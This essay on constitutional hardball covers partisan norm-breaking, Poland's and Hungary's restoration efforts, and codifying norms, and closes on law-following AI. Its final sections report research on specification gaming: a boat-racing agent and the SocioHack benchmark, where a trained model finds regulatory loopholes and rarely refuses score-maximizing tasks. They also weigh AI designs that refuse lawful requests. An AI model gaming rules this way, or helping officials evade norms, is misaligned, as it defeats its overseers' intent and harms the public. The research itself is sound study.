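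In *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball*, Fishkin and Pozen answer that hardball can be reciprocal without being symmetrical. Even in a shutdown, an observer can check which side welcomed it and which side offered to continue existing funding. In the shutdown that began in December 2018, House Democrats repeatedly passed bills to continue funding, while Trump demanded $5.7 billion for a border wall and said he was "proud" to close the government. Fishkin and Pozen also compare the parties' behavior in the states that month. New Jersey Democrats proposed a redistricting plan that favored them, but backed down because prominent Democrats criticized it. National Republicans said little about the lame-duck laws in Wisconsin and Michigan, although Michigan's Republican governor vetoed some of the most contentious bills. In *Hardball vs. Beanball*, Jed Shugerman thinks Fishkin and Pozen understate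 the asymmetry.

Having more opportunities can explain why one party used hardball tactics more often, but not why only that party threatened a default. The case that the parties differed up to 2018 is therefore stronger for the severity of their tactics than for the frequency, and counts easily mislead. For example, Levitsky and Ziblatt, in The New Republic, end a passage about Democratic obstruction with the record 139 filibusters in Bush's last Congress. But Democrats held the majority in that Congress, so most of the senators filibustering were Republicans.

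The differences in kind have also narrowed. Democrats impeached Trump twice, and by Fishkin and Pozen's own funding test they were the ones playing hardball in the 2025 shutdown. Republicans have also gone further than before, for instance with the prosecutions of Trump's critics. In any case, a party's record can't justify a particular act, because the party with the worse record may still be the one wronged in the next dispute.

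### What the injured side can do

The injured side can choose not to retaliate. The best argument for this is that if nobody copies a breach, it may stay an exception, so the norm still exists when both parties want it again. But restraint can also reward the side that broke the norm. Some commentators urged Obama to seat Garland without the Senate's consent, but he did not try, and the Republicans kept the seat.

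The injured party can retaliate in kind, which cancels the other side's gain and may deter the next breach. California's 2025 response to Texas was about as careful as retaliation can be. It targeted the same number of seats, voters approved it, and the map is due to lapse after the 2030 election. But the threat of retaliation did not stop Republicans in Missouri and North Carolina from redrawing their maps. The harm also fell on the wrong people. Republican voters in California lost representation because of what Texas legislators did, and Democrats in Texas got nothing back.

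The third response is anti-hardball, meaning measures that make future hardball more difficult for every party. In *Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball*, Pozen (2019) suggests looking for rules that both sides would choose if they didn't know which of them would hold power. His simplest example is independent commissions for drawing districts. For the Supreme Court, he suggests eighteen-year terms like those Third Way now proposes. These rules remove what either side could gain from hardball, so neither has to trust the other.

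These reforms are hard to pass because whoever benefits from the existing rules has no reason to agree. Pozen accepts that such a reform may require hardball or a credible threat of it. For example, Democrats might threaten to enlarge the Supreme Court to get Republicans to accept fixed terms. But a party loses some of its leverage if it admits it is only bargaining, and it may have to carry out the threat if everyone believes it. Some reforms also help one party more at first. Pozen thinks easier voting would reduce partisan maneuvering over voting rules, but he expected it to favor Democrats for a while, so Republicans had reason to call it a power grab.

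### Restoring legality in Poland and Hungary

Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023, after eight years of Law and Justice rule. President Andrzej Duda could veto its laws, and the coalition lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override him. This made it nearly impossible to use ordinary legislation to reverse the previous government's breaches.

Within a week, the culture minister dismissed the managers of public television and radio, which had become mouthpieces for Law and Justice. A 2016 statute gave the power to dismiss them to a media council the party dominated, but the minister acted under company law, on behalf of the state, which owned the shares. He could point out that the Constitutional Tribunal had found part of the council system unconstitutional in 2016 and that parliament had never fixed it.

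In January 2024 the justice minister removed the national prosecutor, Dariusz Barski. The government could dismiss a national prosecutor only with the president's consent. The minister avoided asking for it by concluding that Barski had never validly held the job, because his return from retirement in 2022 had relied on an expired provision.

Neither legal argument was absurd, but each conveniently avoided an obstacle that the government couldn't remove openly. The best defense is that obeying every rule Law and Justice had written would have left its appointees in place indefinitely, but the next Law and Justice government can use the same methods and cite Tusk's government as precedent. The thousands of judges appointed through a politicized council since 2018 are a harder problem, because many did nothing wrong and have decided many ordinary cases. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional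 experts that advises European governments, warned in 2024 against canceling their appointments all at once and called for some individual assessment. Individual assessment is slow, but it treats these judges better than Law and Justice treated their predecessors.

In Hungary, by contrast, Péter Magyar's party has enough seats to amend the constitution, so it can usually change a law instead of bending one. An amendment could cut short the twelve-year terms that Viktor Orbán's parliament gave constitutional judges and the nine-year term it gave the chief prosecutor. But Orbán did something similar to András Baka, the president of Hungary's supreme court, who lost his post at the start of 2012, three and a half years early, when a constitutional reform replaced the court with a new one. The European Court of Human Rights later found that Baka was actually removed because he had publicly criticized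 the government.

Magyar would do better to remove officials only for reasons that would also apply to his own appointees, and to let a body that his party doesn't control choose the replacements. Raising the majority needed for future changes would also help, but only after the worst of Orbán's changes are undone, because the higher threshold would otherwise protect them.

### Partisans as judges

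In *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat* (2022), Gabor Simonovits, Jennifer McCoy and Levente Littvay found that Americans were more willing to support measures that erode democratic norms when their own party held power. In *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023), Suthan Krishnarajan found that many people who support such measures don't think they are trading democracy for advantage. In experiments in the United States and 22 other democracies, he varied whether a politician broke democratic rules and whether participants liked the policy. Participants tended to see undemocratic behavior as more democratic when it served a policy they wanted, and acceptable behavior as undemocratic when it served one they opposed.

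A sincere defender is therefore not much more reliable than a cynical one. Scholars are probably biased too, which is a reason to take Bernstein's complaint about Fishkin and Pozen's sources seriously. When members of the party that would gain criticize a plan, as Democrats did in New Jersey, their criticism is better evidence than either side's confidence.

### Conditions for a justified breach

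Someone who defends a breach should be able to show that it meets four conditions:

- Proportion: the act answers a serious problem, and nothing milder would have worked.
- Reversibility: if the act turns out to be a mistake, a later majority can undo it.
- Acceptance from opponents: the defender would accept the same act, for the same reason, from the other party.
- Openness: the people responsible say what they are doing and give their real reason.

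Whether breaking a norm is proportionate depends on the kind of harm it does as well as the amount. Fishkin and Pozen think a Senate majority might even improve the system by dropping the custom that lets senators block judges for their home states. But they think it may be impossible to justify officials purging voter rolls by a careless method that mostly removes the other party's voters.

The Republican refusal to consider Garland in 2016 fails most of these conditions. The Senate could have voted him down instead, and a later majority can't take back a lifetime seat. It is also hard to imagine Mitch McConnell accepting his rule about divided government from a Democratic Senate. He did announce the refusal openly, but it is less clear that he gave the real reason, because John McCain promised before the election that Republicans would also unite against any nominee of Hillary Clinton's.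 McCain partly withdrew this promise.

The Democrats' use of the nuclear option in 2013 does better, though not perfectly. The blocked appeals court seats were a serious problem, but Democrats changed the rule for almost every kind of nominee, which was more than the problem required. A later majority could restore the old rule, but not remove the judges confirmed in the meantime. The record on acceptance is mixed, because the new rule helped whichever party had the majority, but Democrats had opposed the same idea in 2005. They acted in public and explained why, although their formal reading of the rule contradicted its text.

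The difference between these two acts has little to do with which party was responsible. The Republicans' 2025 change to confirmations would be about as easy to justify as the Democrats' 2013 change, because it responded to a real delay and a later majority can reverse it.

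## Writing a broken norm into law

When politicians break a norm without a good enough reason, lawmakers can codify it, or write it into law. They must choose what kind of document to use, how precisely to word it and who will enforce it. The results have varied a lot, and these choices explain much of the difference.

### Three choices

Legislators usually write a broken norm into law by passing a statute. Officials who would break a norm may hesitate to break a law, because they fear the courts or because being called a lawbreaker is worse than being called a norm-breaker. But in the United States, a president can veto a bill that responds to his own conduct. A constitutional amendment is much harder to pass than a statute, and much harder to undo. Gould (2021) finds in *Codifying Constitutional Norms* that the two-term limit is the only American norm to have become an amendment.

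A legislature or department can instead adopt an internal rule without anyone else's consent, as the Justice Department did with its policy on White House contacts. Later leaders can drop the rule just as easily. Some Commonwealth governments publish cabinet manuals, which describe the conventions without making them binding. Parliamentum's *Constitutional Conventions in the United States* (2021) calls this "officialisation", to distinguish it from codification.

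Lawmakers also have to choose between a precise rule, such as a speed limit, and a general standard, such as a ban on reckless driving. The norm that presidential candidates release their tax returns would be easy to write as a rule. A norm that officials tell the public the truth could only be a standard, because people would disagree about whether exaggerations and omissions violate it. Gould thinks codifying a norm is often worthwhile if the law can be a rule, but often not if it has to be a standard. Once a standard becomes law, people still argue about what officials must do, but judges may settle the argument.

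Courts can order officials to comply, but only if someone can sue. Even then, a ruling may come too late to help, as it did for the inspectors general whom Trump dismissed without the legally required notice. A written rule can also work through politics alone. Gould imagines a Senate rule stating when a Supreme Court nominee must get a hearing. No court would have enforced it for Merrick Garland in 2016, and the Republican majority could have repealed it. But some senators willing to break a disputed norm might not have broken or repealed a written rule in public.

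| Written rule | Form | Wording | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-term limit, United States, 1951 | Constitutional amendment | Precise | Courts, though nobody has needed them |
| Senate vacancies, Australia, 1977 | Constitutional amendment | Mostly precise | Courts and state parliaments |
| Fixed parliamentary terms, Britain, 2011–2022 | Statute | Precise | Parliament |
| Consent of the Scottish Parliament, Britain, 2016 | Statute | General | Politics only |
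| Counting electoral votes, United States, 2022 | Statute | Precise | Courts and Congress |
| Notice of ministers' appointments, Australia, after 2022 | Statute | Precise | Parliament and the press |

### Rules that have held

The two-term tradition was vaguer than it now looks. George Washington did not think he was setting a precedent when he retired, though Thomas Jefferson later treated the limit as a duty. Theodore Roosevelt argued that it applied only to consecutive terms. Members of Congress had proposed term limits more than two hundred times without success. They began serious work only in late 1945, months after Franklin Roosevelt died in his fourth term, and gained support when Republicans won both houses in 1946. Republicans in Congress supported the Twenty-second Amendment unanimously, and most Democrats opposed it.

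When Congress drafted the Twenty-Second Amendment, it had to settle questions that the two-term tradition had left open. Under the amendment, nobody can be elected president more than twice, and someone who has served more than two years of another president's term can be elected only once. Congress also exempted Harry Truman, who was president at the time.

Every president since then has complied, and no court has had to enforce the limit. In 2025 Trump talked about a third term, but that October he conceded that he was not allowed to run. The wording restricts only who can be *elected* president, so lawyers disagree about whether a two-term president could become vice president and then succeed to the office.

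Australia wrote its convention on Senate vacancies into the constitution two years after the Whitlam dismissal. About 73 percent of voters approved the amendment, with majorities in all six states. A replacement must now come from the departing senator's party and still belong to it when taking the seat. A party can therefore block a nominee it doesn't want, such as the one Queensland chose in 1975, by expelling them. But a state parliament can still fail to choose anyone. In 1987 Tasmania's parliament deadlocked over Labor's candidate, and the seat stayed empty until the next election.

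Malcolm Fraser's government proposed this amendment even though his side had gained from the breach. Both parties had senators who might die or resign under a hostile state government, so both could expect to need the rule. Nobody wrote a rule about whether the Senate may block supply, because the parties had never agreed on one and any wording would have meant declaring one side right about 1975.

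The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 also followed a crisis. The 1887 statute on counting presidential electors' votes was so confusing that Trump's lawyers could argue, in January 2021, that Vice President Mike Pence had the power to reject or delay votes. Pence refused. The new act makes the vice president's role purely ministerial. An objection now needs the support of a fifth of each house, up from one member of each, and disputes over which electors a state has certified can go to court quickly.

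Many Republicans could support this because the next vice president to preside over a count would be Kamala Harris, a Democrat. In January 2025 she presided over the count that confirmed her own defeat, and no member objected. That was an easy test of the act, since she had already conceded. There has not yet been a close election under the act in which the loser refused to accept the result.

### Scott Morrison's secret ministries

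In 2020 and 2021 the Australian prime minister, Scott Morrison, had himself appointed to run five departments besides his own. Parliament, the public and most of the ministers already in charge of those departments did not know. The solicitor-general, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that the appointments were valid. By convention, the governor-general had to follow the prime minister's advice to make them.

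Morrison had justified the first two appointments as insurance in case the health or finance minister fell ill during the pandemic. In *Report of the inquiry into the appointment of the former prime minister*, the former High Court judge Virginia Bell (2022) found them unnecessary, since he could have become acting minister within minutes. The other three had little to do with the pandemic and let him overrule colleagues. He used the powers only once, to refuse applications concerning an offshore petroleum permit.

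These appointments undermined responsible government, the principle that ministers answer to Parliament for their departments. Members of Parliament can't question a minister about a department they don't know he runs. Morrison told the inquiry he had assumed the official gazette would publish the appointments. Bell found this hard to reconcile with Morrison's earlier explanation that he kept them from his ministers so that they wouldn't second-guess themselves. But Morrison had a point when he complained, as SBS reported, that there was no consistent process for publication. When a serving minister took on another department without a public ceremony, the public learned of it only if the prime minister announced it.

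Bell recommended a law requiring the government to publish each appointment as soon as reasonably practicable, and Parliament later passed a disclosure statute. The legislators required a notice, which is easy to check, and left it to Parliament to object. The House of Representatives had already shown that it would when it censured Morrison in November 2022. The legislators didn't define responsible government or limit how many departments a prime minister may run. This approach is probably the best way to use a precise rule to protect a vague principle.

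### Rules that failed

Under the Sewel convention, the UK Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the devolved legislature's consent. In 2016 Parliament added the convention to the statute that governs Scottish devolution. When the UK government prepared to leave the European Union, Scotland's chief law officer argued that any bill to start the process needed the Scottish Parliament's consent.

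In *Miller* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that the new clause had created no enforceable duty. The judges noted that the clause begins "it is recognised", which describes an existing practice rather than imposing an obligation, and that it applies only "normally". They reasoned that Parliament would have used other words if it had wanted a rule that courts could enforce, and that it had instead entrenched Sewel "as a convention". They also cited the Bill of Rights of 1689 as a reason for courts to stay out.

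Scottish scholars disagree about what that achieved. The Law Society of Scotland's *Where courts fear to tread* reports Professor Page's view that the convention binds politicians as much as before, and Aileen McHarg's view that the ruling deprived the clause of meaningful effect. Events in 2018 support McHarg. The Scottish Parliament refused consent to the main Brexit bill, and the UK Parliament passed it anyway. Ministers said that Brexit was not a normal situation, an excuse the statute had made no harder to use.

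Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 was precise but short-lived. Before it, the prime minister could in effect choose the date of an election by asking the monarch to dissolve Parliament. The act set five-year terms and allowed an early election only if two-thirds of all MPs voted for one, or if the Commons passed a formal motion of no confidence and no government won its confidence within 14 days. Gould distinguishes codification, which protects an existing norm, from reform, which changes existing practice. The act was a reform, and it helped the two coalition parties trust each other not to call a sudden election.

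The act also weakened a related convention. In January 2019 MPs rejected Theresa May's Brexit agreement by 230 votes. Before the act, a government that lost so heavily on its central policy might have been expected to resign or call an election. But the act specified the kind of no-confidence vote that could force an election, and May won that vote the next day. When Boris Johnson failed to get the two-thirds majority the act required for an early election later that year, Parliament passed a one-off statute by simple majority to hold one.

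Parliament repealed the 2011 act in 2022 and revived the old power as if the act had never existed. This restored the legal power, but not necessarily the shared understanding of when a prime minister should use it.

### What codification can cost

May's survival is an example of people inferring that whatever the law doesn't forbid is acceptable. In a simpler example from Gould, if Congress banned presidents from trading shares, a president could have a relative trade for him and point out that he had obeyed the law. Before the ban, critics could simply have called the trades a conflict of interest. People can also learn from a written rule exactly what they can do without breaking it.

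When a broken norm is written into law, a loophole may not matter until decades later. Richard Nixon refused to spend nearly $12 billion that Congress had approved, a practice known as impoundment, and in 1974 Congress passed a law against it. The law lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers his request to cancel it. In August 2025 Donald Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the budget year that the money would expire before the 45 days ended. His lawyers could present this as a use of the law's own procedure, but Congress's auditors consider it illegal. The Supreme Court let him withhold most of the money while a legal challenge continued.

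A written rule is also harder to change than a custom when circumstances change. Presidents once stayed in the country throughout their terms, and they could drop that custom when travel and communications improved. Many states kept women out of office only by custom. If those states had written the custom into law, women would have had to get the law repealed before they could run.

### The American proposals

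*After Trump* (Bauer and Goldsmith, 2020), the most detailed plan, came from two former White House and Justice Department lawyers, one who served under a Democrat and one under a Republican. It contains more than fifty proposals on subjects including pardons, conflicts of interest, emergency powers and the independence of law enforcement. Bauer and Goldsmith started from the problem that impeachment and elections don't restrain a president whose conduct is harmful but legal (Harvard Gazette, 2020). They don't expect law to replace norms, but write that "reform of the law can reinvigorate norms" (quoted in Merion West). Much of their plan consists of internal executive branch rules, which depend on the next president wanting to follow them.

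Congressional Democrats put many similar ideas into the Protecting Our Democracy Act. The House passed a version in December 2021 by 220 votes to 208, but the Senate never voted on it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a new *Protecting Our Democracy Act* (2025) in September 2025, and Representative Jamie Raskin introduced the House version (2026) in May 2026, but neither has become law.

The bill's section on pardons shows how little Congress may be able to do. According to Senator Schiff's office (2025), it would do three things:

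- It would require disclosure when a president grants pardons that might serve his own interests or obstruct Congress. This might not survive in court, because the Supreme Court declared in 1974 that Congress cannot modify or diminish the pardon power.
- It would state explicitly that trading a pardon for a bribe is a crime. Despite the Court's 2024 immunity ruling, prosecutors could still charge the person who paid.
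- It would declare that presidents can't pardon themselves. Congress can put its opinion on record, but the courts would decide whether it is right.

Article II of the Constitution creates similar problems for laws on prosecutions and dismissals. The *For Our Republic Act Outline* from Senator Merkley's office includes stronger protection for inspectors general against political removal. After the Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, a law that limits the president's reasons for removing them would be hard to defend. Laws can also fail on free speech grounds, as when appeals courts struck down Ohio and Minnesota laws against false campaign statements. If a court strikes down a codified norm, officials can cite the ruling as permission to break the norm, which may end up weaker than if Congress had never codified it.

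*Trump's opponents are planning efforts to reverse his changes to presidency* (Bendavid, 2026) describes Democrats drafting limits on emergency powers and lawyers planning ways to insulate the Justice Department from the president. But Political Wire's *Will Congress Finally Rein in the Presidency?* (2026) quotes the New York Times as saying that Trump can veto laws but not investigations, so for the next two years Congress can do more to expose breaches than to outlaw them.

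### When it tends to work

Timing matters most. Few legislators want to spend time on a norm before anyone threatens it, and once it is being broken, the party that benefits will usually block a bill to restore it. The best time to legislate is often after whoever broke the norm has left office, as with the two-term limit and the electoral count law. For most norms that Trump has broken, this probably means 2029 at the earliest. The side that gained from a breach may still accept a rule if it expects to need the rule itself, as Fraser's side did in 1977. Agreement is also easier when nobody knows whom the rule will restrain next, as with the two-term limit once it exempted Truman.

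The norm also has to be one that most people already accept and that drafters can state precisely. The Australians could do this for Senate vacancies but not for supply. Where the principle is too vague, a duty to publish or explain may protect it better than a ban. Lawmakers also need to decide who will act when someone breaks the rule, and how quickly. The Sewel clause left this to the politicians the convention was supposed to restrain.

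In January, Senate Democrats could adopt Gould's rule on hearings for Supreme Court nominees without Trump's signature, and by a simple majority if they were willing to use the nuclear option. They have little reason to bind themselves immediately, since they may want to keep seats empty. But they could have the rule take effect in 2029, because nobody yet knows who will hold the presidency or the Senate then.

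## What an AI that checks only written law would do

An AI system that refused only illegal requests would protect only the norms that lawmakers have codified, such as the two-term limit. Some legal scholars want governments to require AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to refuse illegal requests at a minimum.

### The case for law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents in sensitive roles, especially in government, should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when getting caught would hurt its user.

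Human officials who break the law risk prison and lawsuits, but AI agents don't. A would-be dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and bureaucrats, some of whom may refuse. Replacing them with AI agents that obey illegal orders would remove that obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to test whether agents follow the law before using them in such roles. They think punishment afterwards is a weak deterrent, since the law often gives governments and their officials immunity.

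Developers could instead give agents moral values to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law for four reasons:

- Legitimacy: elected legislatures make laws, whereas a small group of people at AI companies would choose the values.
- Authority: lawyers broadly agree on where to find the law, which is in constitutions, statutes, regulations and court rulings. Ethics has no such list.
- Precision: legal rules usually make clearer than moral ones what people have to do.
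- Settling disputes: when people disagree about what a law means, courts can decide.

These are good reasons, and they also count against letting an AI enforce conventions. No legislature voted for the conventions, nobody keeps an agreed list of them, their limits are often vague, and courts rarely rule on them. An AI company that chose which conventions its product would defend would be taking sides in disputes between political parties.

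O'Keefe and colleagues accept that many immoral acts are legal and that agents may need limits beyond the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on building legal rules and methods into AI systems, calls compliance with law a "lower bound" that is necessary but not sufficient.

### How hardball passes the check

Hardball is lawful by definition, so an AI that checks only written law would allow it. The firing of inspectors general in January 2025 shows how little such a check might change. A law-following agent should have refused to draft the emails that fired them without notice to Congress. But it could then have drafted the notices and scheduled the same emails for a month later, and the mass dismissal would still have broken the norm.

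The argument about would-be dictators has a similar gap, because human staff sometimes resist lawful orders too. Erik Siebert reportedly doubted the evidence against James Comey and Letitia James, but a law-following AI agent in his office might have prepared the indictments anyway, because the legal standard for an indictment is so low.

Some hardball is only barely defensible legally, so whether the agent objects depends on how it works out what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss one method, predicting how a court would rule, but admit that it works badly for the many legal rules that bind the executive and are unlikely to reach a court. The Senate's nuclear option raises the same problem. An agent that read Rule XXII literally would object to it, while an agent that predicted court rulings would find nothing wrong.

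The president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require government agents to reject such an interpretation. If agents have to accept it, an administration can approve its own hardball. It could do so with Schedule Policy/Career, for example, at least until the courts rule.

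### Letter or purpose

In August 2025 more than forty scholars met in Cambridge, England, to discuss the proposal. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists among the open questions whether such an AI should be a textualist or a purposivist. A textualist goes by the ordinary meaning of a law's words, and a purposivist by what the law was supposed to achieve. A purposivist AI would catch more hardball, because it could object to a plan that fits the words of a statute but defeats its aim.

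Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, sees problems with following either the letter or the spirit of the law. An agent that follows the letter may choose the nearest plan that the wording doesn't forbid. Following the spirit requires working out what the law is for, which takes moral and social judgment. In her view this "collapses back into value alignment", the attempt to give AI systems the right values, with all the disagreement that law was supposed to avoid.

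"Collapses" is too strong for most statutes. A judge who looks for a statute's purpose can use its other sections, its history and earlier rulings. People will still disagree, but much less than if they were asking only what is right. The objection is more convincing for constitutional provisions, which are often short and serve several purposes. The Senate's power over appointments exists both to check the president and to get courts staffed, and in 2016 each party could appeal to one of these.

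Kolt and colleagues warn that an AI which ignores "background norms, practices, and conventions" could do harm while obeying the letter of the law. They suggest teaching AI systems accepted methods of legal reasoning and having them treat law as a standard for their own conduct, not just a set of penalties to avoid. They also point to professional rules that forbid lawyers from making frivolous claims. A similar rule would stop the weakest legal arguments for hardball, but much hardball uses powers that the law clearly grants.

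Following the letter of the law can also make an AI too strict. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of language models that refuse to help people get around bad rules, gives the example of a park that bans vehicles and a parent whose child uses a motorized wheelchair. A strict textualist would refuse to help the parent, although the wheelchair causes none of the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

### Experiments on text and purpose

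In a 2022 study covering 15 countries, Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues found that people mostly follow a rule's text when it conflicts with the rule's purpose, and that legal experts do so more than laypeople. The researchers also had pairs of players judge cases without communicating and rewarded them for giving the same answer. This pushed players further toward the text, probably because it was the one thing each knew the other could see. A textualist AI has a similar advantage, because two parties that distrust each other could at least predict what it would do.

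*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) compared how language models and 115 people applied simple rules, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs that exists to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A guide dog breaks the text of this rule but not its purpose, and a badly behaved pet monkey does the reverse. Both people and models took text and purpose into account. To check whether the models were repeating published results, the researchers also wrote new cases, which went online only after the first four models had finished training. Those models still gave answers close to people's. In a later test of four newer models, the typical correlation with human answers was about 0.91.

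The monkey case is the one that resembles hardball. In another of the experiments, when someone had violated only a rule's purpose, Claude 3 Opus judged that they had broken the rule 18 to 24 percent of the time, depending on the instructions, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did so 46 to 49 percent of the time. When someone had violated only the text, Claude 3 Opus judged that they had broken the rule at least 89 percent of the time. Both models are now old. In more recent models, allowing more reasoning usually made no detectable difference, though it moved the judgments of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-oss somewhat toward the rule's purpose.

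Language models therefore seem able to read a rule for its purpose, but these experiments made it easy by stating what each rule was for. In a dispute over hardball, the two sides usually disagree about what the rule is for.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the appeal varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and how well the lower court's decision fit precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but precedent did not, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Prompts meant to make it behave more like a human judge failed. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) concludes that AI should support human judges without trying to replicate everything they do.

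An AI that gives weight only to legal materials would not be swayed by sympathy for either party, which would be an advantage when it has to assess the conduct of both. But it will also overlook unwritten conventions.

### Specification gaming and SocioHack

An AI system can satisfy the letter of its objective while defeating its designers' purpose, which AI researchers call specification gaming. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 percent higher than human players on average without finishing the race.

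Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether the same thing happens when the objective sits inside a system of regulations. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, and removed the fixes. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those systems to fictional worlds. Training went in rounds:

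1. A language model, Qwen3-30B, reads the rules, the scoring system and a list of patches for loopholes it has already used. Its task is to get a high score, and nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
2. The model writes several plans.
3. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates what each plan would achieve and scores it. A plan that violates a patch earns nothing.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write plans like the ones that scored well.
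5. The system turns each successful loophole into a new patch and adds it to the list for the next round.

In the 32 real systems, the model rediscovered 61.25 percent of the loopholes that the authorities had patched. Four other models found 46 to 52 percent after the same training.

When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the systems, the model kept finding loopholes despite the patches. Its later plans often adapted the old trick to the wording of the patch. Congress has had the same problem with the 1974 law on impoundment, whose own procedure gave Donald Trump a way to let foreign aid money expire.

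The usual safeguards did little. Models often refused direct requests for loopholes but almost never refused when the task was to maximize a score. Asked to check its own plans, the trained model flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes.

Training matters less here than the headline figure suggests, because the same model found about 54 percent of the historical loopholes without extra training when it wrote an equally large number of plans. In the fictional worlds, that method did better than training, with 61 percent against 52. The historical loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have read about many of them. AI models ran the simulations and graded the results, though human reviewers agreed with the grader on 93 of 100 sampled judgments. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage. But an official who wants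 a lawful way around a norm may not need a specially trained model, since an ordinary one already seems able to find many.

### How far the analogy holds

Constitutional hardball resembles specification gaming because politicians satisfy a written rule while defeating what others expected of it. But anyone could ask the boat race's designers what they wanted. They would have said that the boat should finish, and they could have changed the scoring the same afternoon. A convention has many authors. Some are dead and the rest belong to rival parties, and they disagree about what it requires, so nobody can rewrite it alone.

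The designers can also settle whether the boat went wrong, but no one has that authority over constitutional hardball, which is sometimes justified. H. H. Asquith's threat to flood the House of Lords with new peers, for example, went against how the Lords expected the king to use his power, but it was still defensible.

The most important difference is that in hardball a human official games the rules, so an AI that helps is doing exactly what its user wants, whereas the boat agent did something its makers didn't want. Making AI systems more faithful to their users' intentions is a good cure for specification gaming, but it would make them better at helping with hardball.

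SocioHack falls between the two. In one of its systems, a traveler wants to reach a destination as cheaply as possible. The model's plan includes "hidden city" ticketing, booking a longer trip that costs less and getting off at the connection. This exploits the airline's rules for the traveler's benefit, though the task never mentioned loopholes. In the same way, a legislator might ask an AI only for a map that wins his party the most seats, and get one that breaks a convention he hadn't considered. A warning would be most useful to someone like him, but an AI that checks only legality wouldn't give one.

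### Where reading for purpose stops

People use "the spirit of the law" in two senses. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) describes the letter as the expectations people have written down, and the spirit as including those they hold but haven't written down. In this broad sense, a convention is part of the law's spirit. But purposivist judges usually look for something narrower, the aim of a particular text, which requires a text.

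| Act | Judged by the words | Judged by the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Firing inspectors general without notice, 2025 | Illegal | Illegal |
| Asking to cancel foreign aid so late that the money expires, 2025 | Arguably legal | Probably illegal, since the 1974 law exists to stop presidents from withholding approved money |
| Firing James Comey, 2017 | Legal on its face | Doubtful, since the ten-year term suggests independence but Congress did not limit removal |
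| Refusing to consider Merrick Garland, 2016 | Legal | Unclear, since the Constitution gives the Senate a power without explaining how to use it |
| Redrawing the Texas map, 2025 | Legal | Legal under federal law, since no federal statute covers mid-decade maps |

Reading laws for their purpose makes the clearest difference to the foreign aid request, where Congress had passed a law with a known aim. It makes no difference to the Texas map, which an agent could object to only with the kind of evidence the Jennings test requires.

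O'Keefe and colleagues record another idea from the Cambridge workshop, that AI agents might owe a duty of loyalty to the general public or even to the Constitution, as well as to their users. That duty could extend beyond statutes. But the agent would have to decide what loyalty to the Constitution requires, and in most disputes over hardball, both sides have claimed to be loyal to it.

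## Instructing and testing an AI on lawful but norm-breaking requests

An AI agent told to be loyal to the Constitution still has to work out what loyalty requires. Developers can give it more specific instructions. Four designs are worth comparing:

- Law-only: the AI refuses illegal requests and helps with everything else.
- List: it also refuses requests that break a convention on a published list.
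- Three-question: it asks whether the process is one both sides would accept as fair, whether anyone could still check or undo the result, and whether the people responsible will be open about what they are doing. It refuses lawful plans only when the answers are clearly bad.
- Disclosure: it helps with any lawful request, but tells the user which norm is at stake, how good the evidence for the norm is, and what a milder plan would look like.

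### Four requests

Suppose four officials ask an AI for help. A Senate leader's aide wants a memo defending a refusal to give a Supreme Court nominee a hearing. A legislator whose party has just lost the governorship wants a bill that moves the new governor's appointment powers to an official from the legislator's party. A White House aide wants a plan to replace every inspector general. A Justice Department official asks what crimes a named opposition politician might have committed.

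| Request | Law-only | List | Three-question | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo against a hearing | Writes it | Depends on the list | Writes it, with objections | Writes it and describes the norm |
| Lame-duck bill | Drafts it, with legal warnings | Probably drafts it | Probably refuses, and suggests a later start date | Drafts it and suggests a later start date |
| Replacing watchdogs | Plans it, with proper notice | Probably refuses | Refuses unless oversight continues | Plans it and describes the norm |
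| Charges against a rival | Searches, unless the user admits a political motive | Refuses | Refuses | Searches and warns the user |

Disclosure works best for the nominee memo. The AI could add that nominees have routinely had hearings since the 1950s, that the majority could vote the nominee down instead, and that the other party will probably quote the memo one day. Arguing one side of a dispute is normal political work, and senators would have to defend the argument in public. A list limited to conventions that both parties accept would help less, because it would leave out the duty to consider nominees. The evidence for that duty is fairly good, but Republicans denied it in 2016 and Democrats may deny it next year.

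The lame-duck bill is also hard to cover with a list. A rule against stripping powers from an office the party has just lost is well justified but, as North Carolina shows, poorly obeyed. The three questions work better here, because the legislator wants to act before voters can respond to a transfer of power they didn't choose. If he says the reform is good government, the AI can offer to draft it to take effect after the next election for governor.

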